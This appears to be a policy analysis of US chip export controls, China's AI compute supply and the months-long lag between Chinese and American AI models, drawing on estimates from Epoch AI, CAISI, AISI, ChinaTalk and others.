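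The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar percentages. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei's output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster. It also assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. Miller, writing for AI Frontiers in mid-2025, had quoted the US commerce secretary's figure of 200,000. Forecasts of Huawei's output have been much too low before, although foreign parts account for much of the difference.

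### A large share of a small market

Chinese chips look much more successful when measured by their share of the Chinese market. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have half of that market in 2026, according to CSIS. Morgan Stanley expects them to meet 86% of Chinese demand by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

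These figures are consistent with Epoch AI's, because Chinese suppliers can have a large share of a market that is short of chips. Suppose China buys 1 million H100e of American chips in a year and 500,000 of its own, giving Chinese suppliers a third of the market. The next year, imports stop and Chinese production rises to 700,000. Chinese suppliers now have the whole market, but the country gets less than half as much new compute as the year before.

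### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

The Chinese government has put an estimated $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, but Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips because those were better. CSIS argues that the export controls gave them a reason to switch to domestic suppliers, since an American supplier might have to cut them off at any time. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024, and 35% in 2025, which was above the official target of 30%. CSIS thinks these gains probably came from equipment for older generations of chips.

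*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made chips part of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. FDD argues that the controls make those plans harder to achieve by denying China lithography machines, HBM and design software. The controls could still have sped up the drive, as CSIS claims, even though they didn't start it.

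Miller argues in AI Frontiers that controls on chipmaking tools have greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese companies interested in American chips, since Huawei can't make enough. But he says controls on the chips themselves send customers to Huawei.

Those extra customers can't raise Huawei's production much while memory is scarce, and Huawei already has more orders than Chinese factories can easily fill. But they do give Huawei money to invest and developers who will find the faults in CANN. Banning sales of the H200 therefore probably makes little difference to the number of Ascends next year, but it could make Huawei a stronger competitor in five years. This is a fair objection to banning chip sales, but a much weaker one to controls on lithography and memory, because those are the things Huawei lacks.

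### What happened to firms under earlier controls

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study of earlier American controls, compared Chinese companies on American export control lists with similar companies that were not on them. The listed companies lost American suppliers and found Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Some also bought more from other countries. The American suppliers could not find new customers. Their revenue fell by 8.6% compared with similar firms, and together they lost about $130 billion in market value.

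*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that being put on the Entity List reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but on average did not drive companies out of business.

The evidence on how export controls affect innovation is mixed. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18, so the paper compares companies that imported the restricted goods with companies that imported goods removed from the list. Companies that imported the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of those goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

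Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, which produced fewer and worse patents. The decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors. Losing a product gives a company a reason to develop a replacement, but losing experienced collaborators makes that harder, so both results may be right. (Albertson and colleagues list four other recent papers in which companies on the Entity List did more research or patenting.)

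The two studies agree about companies further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, which fits what CSIS says about Chinese toolmakers. But neither study covers the 2022 chip controls, and patents are weak evidence of whether CXMT can make HBM at a good yield. The controls have probably sped up Chinese substitution in older chips and tools, where Chinese products were already close to good enough. China still lacks the machines and memory for the best AI chips, and the controls seem to have slowed its progress on them.

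### Beijing's limits on American chips

The Chinese government has also kept American chips out. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly ordered telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. When Washington agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May 2026, five months after Trump approved the sales. CSIS reports that Chinese officials discouraged purchases "unless absolutely necessary" and were planning to cap companies' imports of advanced chips.

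Brookings compares this policy to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. China kept both out of domestic payments in the early 2000s, although their networks were better, until its own UnionPay could compete. Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. Chinese officials may likewise accept worse AI models for some years to build a strong chip industry. They also saw the US ban the H20 after Chinese companies had come to rely on it, and have good reason to expect that it would do the same with the H200.

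Brookings goes further, claiming that China doesn't need American chips and that American companies have "exactly zero market share" there, with no prospect of recovering it. This was too strong, given that Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October and Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to smuggle and rent American chips. Brookings itself says they would be delighted to have more. Beijing seems to be rationing American chips, letting some in when developers need them while reserving most of the demand for Chinese suppliers.

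Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have a reason to want a choice of chip suppliers, because Huawei competes with them in cloud computing. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, which it claims are comparable to Nvidia's H20.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Few well-known Chinese models were trained on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that, of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reported exception was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, followed a year later by the company's reasoning model, Spark X1. Both reportedly used only Chinese hardware, but these reports are weaker evidence than the tests on physical chips that linked DeepSeek's models to Nvidia.

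Huawei has trained models on Ascends too. As of mid-2025, the training runs it had disclosed used only several thousand chips, far fewer than the largest American runs, so they do not show that training on Ascends works at the scale of a frontier model.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips can be very difficult. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

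A model that runs on Chinese chips may still have been trained on American ones. Brookings notes that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this doesn't show that the company no longer needs Nvidia. Both V4 models show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek probably trained them on American hardware and then adapted them so that customers could run them on Huawei's.

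## How much computing power China has

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the world's AI compute was in China and 72% was in the United States. The estimates cover chips acquired since 2022, including those that China makes itself. Chinese developers can use more than that 10% because they also rent chips abroad.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI made this estimate from customs records and production data. Most countries import their AI chips, so import records give a rough idea of where the chips went. Chips that China makes for its own use don't cross a border, so Epoch AI had to estimate their number from production data.

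Customs counts assign chips to the country that imported them, even when a company from another country uses them. The Blackwell chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia therefore count as Malaysian. This problem is common because most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out. Smuggling also distorts the count, because smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify the paperwork.

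The United States has about seven times as much AI compute located within its borders as China. But the estimate goes back to 2022 and includes chips that Nvidia could freely sell to China at the time, so it doesn't measure the American advantage in the newest chips.

### Counting the chips by source

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk tried to add up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates:

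| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. H20s provide nearly half of the legally purchased compute. Chinese chips add up to 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei made about 700,000. The count leaves out H200s, which had not yet arrived, and doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

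The range for the total seems to come from adding the four low figures and then the four high ones. That probably makes it too wide, since all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the roughly 20 million in the world at the time. This is close to Epoch AI's 10%, but ChinaTalk took many of its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not independent. With the rented chips, China's share rises to 14%.

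The Chinese government has published a lower figure. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 million trillion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025. An H100 performs about 990 trillion, so this equals roughly 800,000 H100e. The official figure is from an earlier date than ChinaTalk's and probably leaves out many smuggled chips.

### Counting the work instead

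Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China would need for the AI work it does. His calculation has four steps:

1. Running every chatbot, business service, recommendation system and other AI product takes 237,000 H100e working continuously.
2. Inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that requires another 128,000 H100e.
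4. These add up to about 558,000 H100e. If that is 20% of all the chips China has, the total is 2.8 million.

This almost exactly matches the chip count, which Corvino rounds to 2.7 million. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished, but the match is still weak confirmation because the result depends heavily on the 20%, which Corvino based on conversations and other people's estimates. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Any percentage between about 12% and 31% would have put the total within the range of the chip count, so the two methods were likely to agree whether or not the 20% was right.

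The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. Averaged over the year, training uses only about 34,000 H100e. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 in use at any moment. If that is 20% of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's estimate.

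The chip count lists rented and smuggled chips separately, while the workload count includes them only implicitly, since the work needs chips regardless of where they are or how they were obtained. The workload count therefore can't show how much of the work runs in Malaysia or on smuggled chips.

### What one large site can do

Chips spread across many sites can run AI models for customers but can't easily train a frontier model, so the size of a country's largest sites matters as well as its total computing power.

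Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. A training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take nearly three and a half years at Horinger, even if Huawei's chips achieved the same share of their peak speed as those at Colossus 2.

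| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Compute per megawatt | 480 H100e | 1,180 H100e |
| Cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money per unit of compute, so China would have to spend far more than the United States to build an equally powerful site, even if it had enough chips.

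Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI looked at satellite images for signs that each building was running, such as moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers. It estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment, and its compute from company statements and the chips' efficiency. The 7% may already be out of date, because Colossus 2 is growing. Epoch AI has also listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, and if its compute grew in proportion to its power, Horinger's share would be about 5.5%.

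The largest known AI data centre in the world had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, and Horinger reached that size two years later. Since then the record has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while Horinger should reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly ByteDance's, with 123,000 H100e, or 11% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. If the site keeps using Huawei's 910C, it will need roughly 345,000 more of them, which is most of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Researchers may not have found still larger sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

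Some of the biggest planned sites are for inference rather than training. DeepSeek plans to run inference on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Chinese companies could get round the lack of large sites at home by training abroad. The chips in a training run have to be close to one another but not to the engineers, so a company could do the whole run in Malaysia. Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, therefore doesn't seem a good reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that companies can train abroad at scale. The American rental rule of November 2026 is a bigger obstacle, and China's limits on sending user data abroad may be too.

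The largest Chinese sites are big enough for now to train the models that Chinese developers are known to have trained, which probably needed a few thousand Blackwell chips at most. Site size would limit a developer that wanted to train a model many times larger or run many big experiments at once.

### What unlimited H200 sales could have done

How much of this gap could American policy have closed? In December 2025, just before Trump approved the H200, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much new compute each country would get from chips made in 2026. These are its estimates of the American advantage:

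| Scenario | With 8-bit arithmetic | With 4-bit arithmetic where chips support it |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, lower Chinese demand | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, higher Chinese demand | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

(IFP's summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure, but its detailed results give 1.3.)

The two columns differ because Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while Hopper and Huawei chips can't do 4-bit arithmetic. IFP assumed that about 70% of new American compute could benefit. If that 70% becomes three times as fast and the rest stays the same, total compute is multiplied by 2.4 (0.3 + 0.7 × 3), which turns a 21-fold advantage into a roughly 50-fold one. The gain is smaller with H200 sales, partly because China also has some smuggled Blackwells.

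Numbers stored in fewer bits carry less information and can make a model worse. Experts told IFP that no company was yet using pure 4-bit arithmetic for training, so in late 2025 the first column was the better guide to training.

Chinese demand matters more than the number format. A 21-fold American advantage means China gets only about 5% as much new compute as the United States, so even modest purchases change the ratio sharply. At an advantage of 4.0, China gets 25% as much. If American supply stayed the same, four-fifths of China's new compute in that scenario would be imported or smuggled. IFP also assumed that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies, because an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same training power.

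H200s and Blackwells use the same type of memory and similar packaging, so when factories are full, making more H200s for China leaves fewer Blackwells for American customers. If factories can expand, making H200s for China reduces the American supply by less.

The Council on Foreign Relations found that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The licences allowed far fewer chips. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), they reportedly allowed each customer 75,000, so ten approved buyers could have bought 750,000 in total.

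### What China received

IFP expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s and noted that Beijing had not restricted them. In another forecast, licensed H200s would supply about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026. Beijing then held back most of the H200s.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October, enough for about 70,000 chips, may include other Hopper products (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

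By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. They would have added about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is only $4,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sales, other sellers may have supplied them, or the figure may be too high. Prices suggest that few H200s reached the mainland. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that a server with eight of them sold for about $900,000 in late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier.

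A rough calculation puts the American advantage in 2026 between IFP's extremes. If the United States gets 72% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make, it will receive about 16.6 million. China would get about 1.1 million from Huawei and other domestic designers, 70,000 from licensed Hoppers and, if smugglers match their 2025 total, another 500,000. The American advantage would then be about tenfold, and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would raise it further. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter alone, more than all the compute ChinaTalk found inside China.

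This leaves out one potentially large source. Sen reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. The cards are weak enough to export without a licence, which means their TPP must be below 4,800, or 30% of an H100's. Three million of them would therefore come to at most 900,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei's entire production for 2026. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that large numbers of weak chips matter less for the course of AI than a concentration of the best ones. If Nvidia delivers the cards, they will probably be more useful for serving customers than for training a frontier model.

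## Whether less computing power has slowed Chinese models

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to nine months, depending on the test. A simple calculation from the two countries' compute puts China more than a year behind, so Chinese developers have done better than their chip supply alone would suggest. The controls may still have worked, since those developers might have done even better with more chips. But they also have much less money than American developers, so the remaining gap may not be due to chips.

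### How far behind Chinese models are

The longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on dozens of tests into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first did better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Kimi was a little under seven months behind. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months in that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

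Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes seven months, not four. The two measures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. When a new American model far exceeds the old record, an open model that has just passed the old record is many points behind, but its lag in months is counted only from the date of the jump.

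The open-weight lag, meaning how far the best open-weight models trail the best models overall, is a different measure from China's lag, though people often quote it as China's. The best open-weight models are usually Chinese, but OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its flagships, such as Qwen3-Max, private. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would vanish, but China would be as far behind as before. If the leading Chinese developer kept its best model closed, the open-weight lag would overstate China's.

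The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam, using a statistical method from educational testing. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits its scale to models' test results in cybersecurity, software, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, giving the five areas equal weight. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. A 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

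DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A developer can train a model on the questions from public tests, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to report. CAISI committed to its list of nine tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

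There is also some reason to be wary of CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, the agency that enforces the chip controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI may have a political agenda. But its next results were more favorable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months before it.

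Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber skills with 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and by having them attack simulated company networks, which takes dozens of steps. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated networks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

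The narrower gap may not have lasted. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. In July the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, against the latest American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

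| Test | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber tests (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

In October 2026 a newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

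A small difference in scores doesn't show how far behind in time Chinese models are. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These figures are much quoted, but the gap varies widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were 3 percentage points apart on the mathematics problems and 34 apart on PortBench. When both models get nearly everything right, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work.

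It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. The chart in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation shows it widening, while the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it holding roughly steady, as The Decoder pointed out. The latest scores look worse for China. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, which slightly hurt Chinese models, so part of the apparent widening comes from that change. The lag could reach nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

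### What the compute gap alone would predict

Suppose the compute behind the best American models grows g times a year, and a rival always has 1/r as much. The rival then has as much compute today as the Americans had L years ago, where g^L = r. Solving for L gives

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln g

The United States has about 7.2 times as much compute as China. If g, the yearly growth factor, is 5, roughly the rate of recent years, the lag is ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.2 years (15 months). This is only an illustration, since it assumes that each country's best model uses the same share of national compute and that only compute matters.

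According to the formula, a policy that doubles the American computing advantage should add about five months to the lag, whether the advantage goes from 2 to 4 or from 8 to 16. Slower growth at the frontier also lengthens the lag, because the rival takes longer to reach the compute the leader has now. If g were 2.5, the same ratio of 7.2 would give a lag of 26 months.

The observed lag is about half of what the formula gives. One of several possible reasons is that Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which the national compute figure leaves out. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips raises China's share of the world's compute to 14% and lowers the American advantage to about 5.1, which reduces the predicted lag to 12 months.

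Chinese developers may also concentrate their chips on fewer runs. A company that needs a few thousand Blackwells for a training run may be able to get them even if China as a whole is very short of chips. American developers have more compute, but they also have many more paying customers to serve with it. If a Chinese developer puts twice as large a share of its country's compute into its best model as an American developer does, the advantage of 5.1 is halved and the predicted lag falls to seven months.

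Shared methods could have the same effect. A Chinese developer today may have only as much compute as the Americans had a year ago, but it can use this year's methods, many of which researchers have published. The formula then becomes

lag in years = ln r ÷ (ln g + ln a)

where a is the yearly gain from better methods. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, a is 3, and the frontier in effect advances 15 times a year. These are the results under each set of assumptions:

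| Assumptions | American advantage | Yearly growth | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside each country only | 7.2 | 5 | 15 months |
| Rented chips included | 5.1 | 5 | 12 months |
| Rented chips, and twice the concentration | 2.6 | 5 | 7 months |
| Rented chips, and shared methods | 5.1 | 15 | 7 months |

The last two rows both match the average lag on the ECI, but for completely different reasons. Distillation could easily be the basis for another explanation. A seven-month lag is therefore compatible with compute mattering a great deal, and we can't infer from it which of the other factors made up for the shortage.

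### What DeepSeek did and didn't prove

The most popular argument that compute matters less than people thought began with DeepSeek. The company released V3 in December 2024 and, the following month, R1, a version that reasons at length before answering. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. DeepSeek said that V3's final training run had taken 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips about two months, which would cost $5.6 million at normal rental prices, excluding research and failed experiments. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or even that they had forced DeepSeek to be more inventive.

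DeepSeek was very efficient. R1 took about 4 trillion trillion operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, took about 350 trillion trillion and got almost the same ECI score. But that score was for a version of Grok 3 that didn't reason at length, so much of the difference probably comes from R1's use of extended reasoning, a new technique that OpenAI had already shown to work. Efficiency also varies widely among American developers. Epoch AI's more speculative estimates suggest that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Even where access to compute is unrestricted, it seems to be a poor guide to how good any one model will be.

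DeepSeek also trained V3 on chips that the original rules allowed but the current rules block, so its success is weak evidence against the current controls.

DeepSeek's progress after R1 is better evidence, and it suggests that Chinese developers still need large amounts of compute. If they didn't, DeepSeek should have stayed close to the frontier or caught up with it. But its next major model, V4, came out 15 months after R1 and was eight months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek also seems to have used better chips for V4, since both versions carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

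In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 more seriously challenged the idea that China is well behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

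That now looks premature. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. A release-day ranking tends to favor the new Chinese model because the American models it is compared with may be months old. *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, also points out that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was a good model, but roughly as good as expected from China at that date.

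K3 is also weak evidence that compute is unimportant. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4 and more than any earlier open-weight model, and there are signs that it too was developed with Blackwell chips. Developers known for their efficiency used more compute as soon as they could get it, which suggests they think it still matters.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and collects its answers and, if possible, its reasoning to use as training data. This saves compute because the new model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

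Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if the accusations are true, we can't tell from them how much of a model's ability came from copying.

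If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, the observed lag understates the effect of the chip shortage, because their models benefit from American compute. A company that relied on distillation alone would also always be some months behind, because it could start copying a model only after gaining access to it.

The Decoder offers distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results in cyber tests. This makes some sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many dangerous cyber requests, so Moonshot couldn't train on those answers. But GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, where it was six months behind overall and only four months behind in cybersecurity. Perhaps Z.ai distilled less than Moonshot or trained harder on cyber tasks, or perhaps distillation isn't the reason for K3's weakness.

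American developers have been making distillation harder. They hide much of their models' reasoning, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information has reported that DeepSeek is having trouble with the change. If the defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind even with the same supply of chips.

### Signs that chips are holding developers back

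Chinese developers have sometimes said that a lack of computing power has held them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power.

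In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November he said Tencent would spend less on equipment than planned, and gave the supply of AI chips as the reason. The two statements are consistent if Tencent kept its stockpile for training and ran short of chips for everything else. Company leaders also have their own reasons for talking about chips, since they can blame a shortage for a disappointing model or reassure investors by pointing to a large stockpile.

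Companies' actions are better evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than $35 billion of weak graphics cards, which they would hardly have done if they could have bought Blackwells freely. The steep rise in the price of H200 servers also suggests that buyers wanted many more than they could get. Epoch AI found from job postings that Chinese developers are still looking for engineers who know Nvidia's software.

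Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also suggest a limit of some kind. Flagship models that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot released between December 2024 and November 2025 each took between 3.4 and 4.8 trillion trillion operations to train, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. The amount grew little over the year, although the models improved a good deal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an exception, at perhaps 15 trillion trillion, but that estimate is speculative and still below the figure for GPT-4. These figures can't show whether the developers lacked chips or the money to buy them.

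The American rental rule of November 2026 provides the most direct evidence so far. About a week after it took effect, Reuters reported that Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware relays both reports. Zhipu can't have become much poorer in a week, and the chips still existed, so the rule is the obvious cause of the delay. But the delay doesn't show that Zhipu's models are worse. Zhipu might have finished training and lacked only the chips to run the new model for customers.

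The main evidence against a slowdown comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model, with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on Chinese chips. According to Fortune (2026), the model was as good as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic released in February 2026, which would put it about five months behind in July. Fortune quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, as saying this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began.

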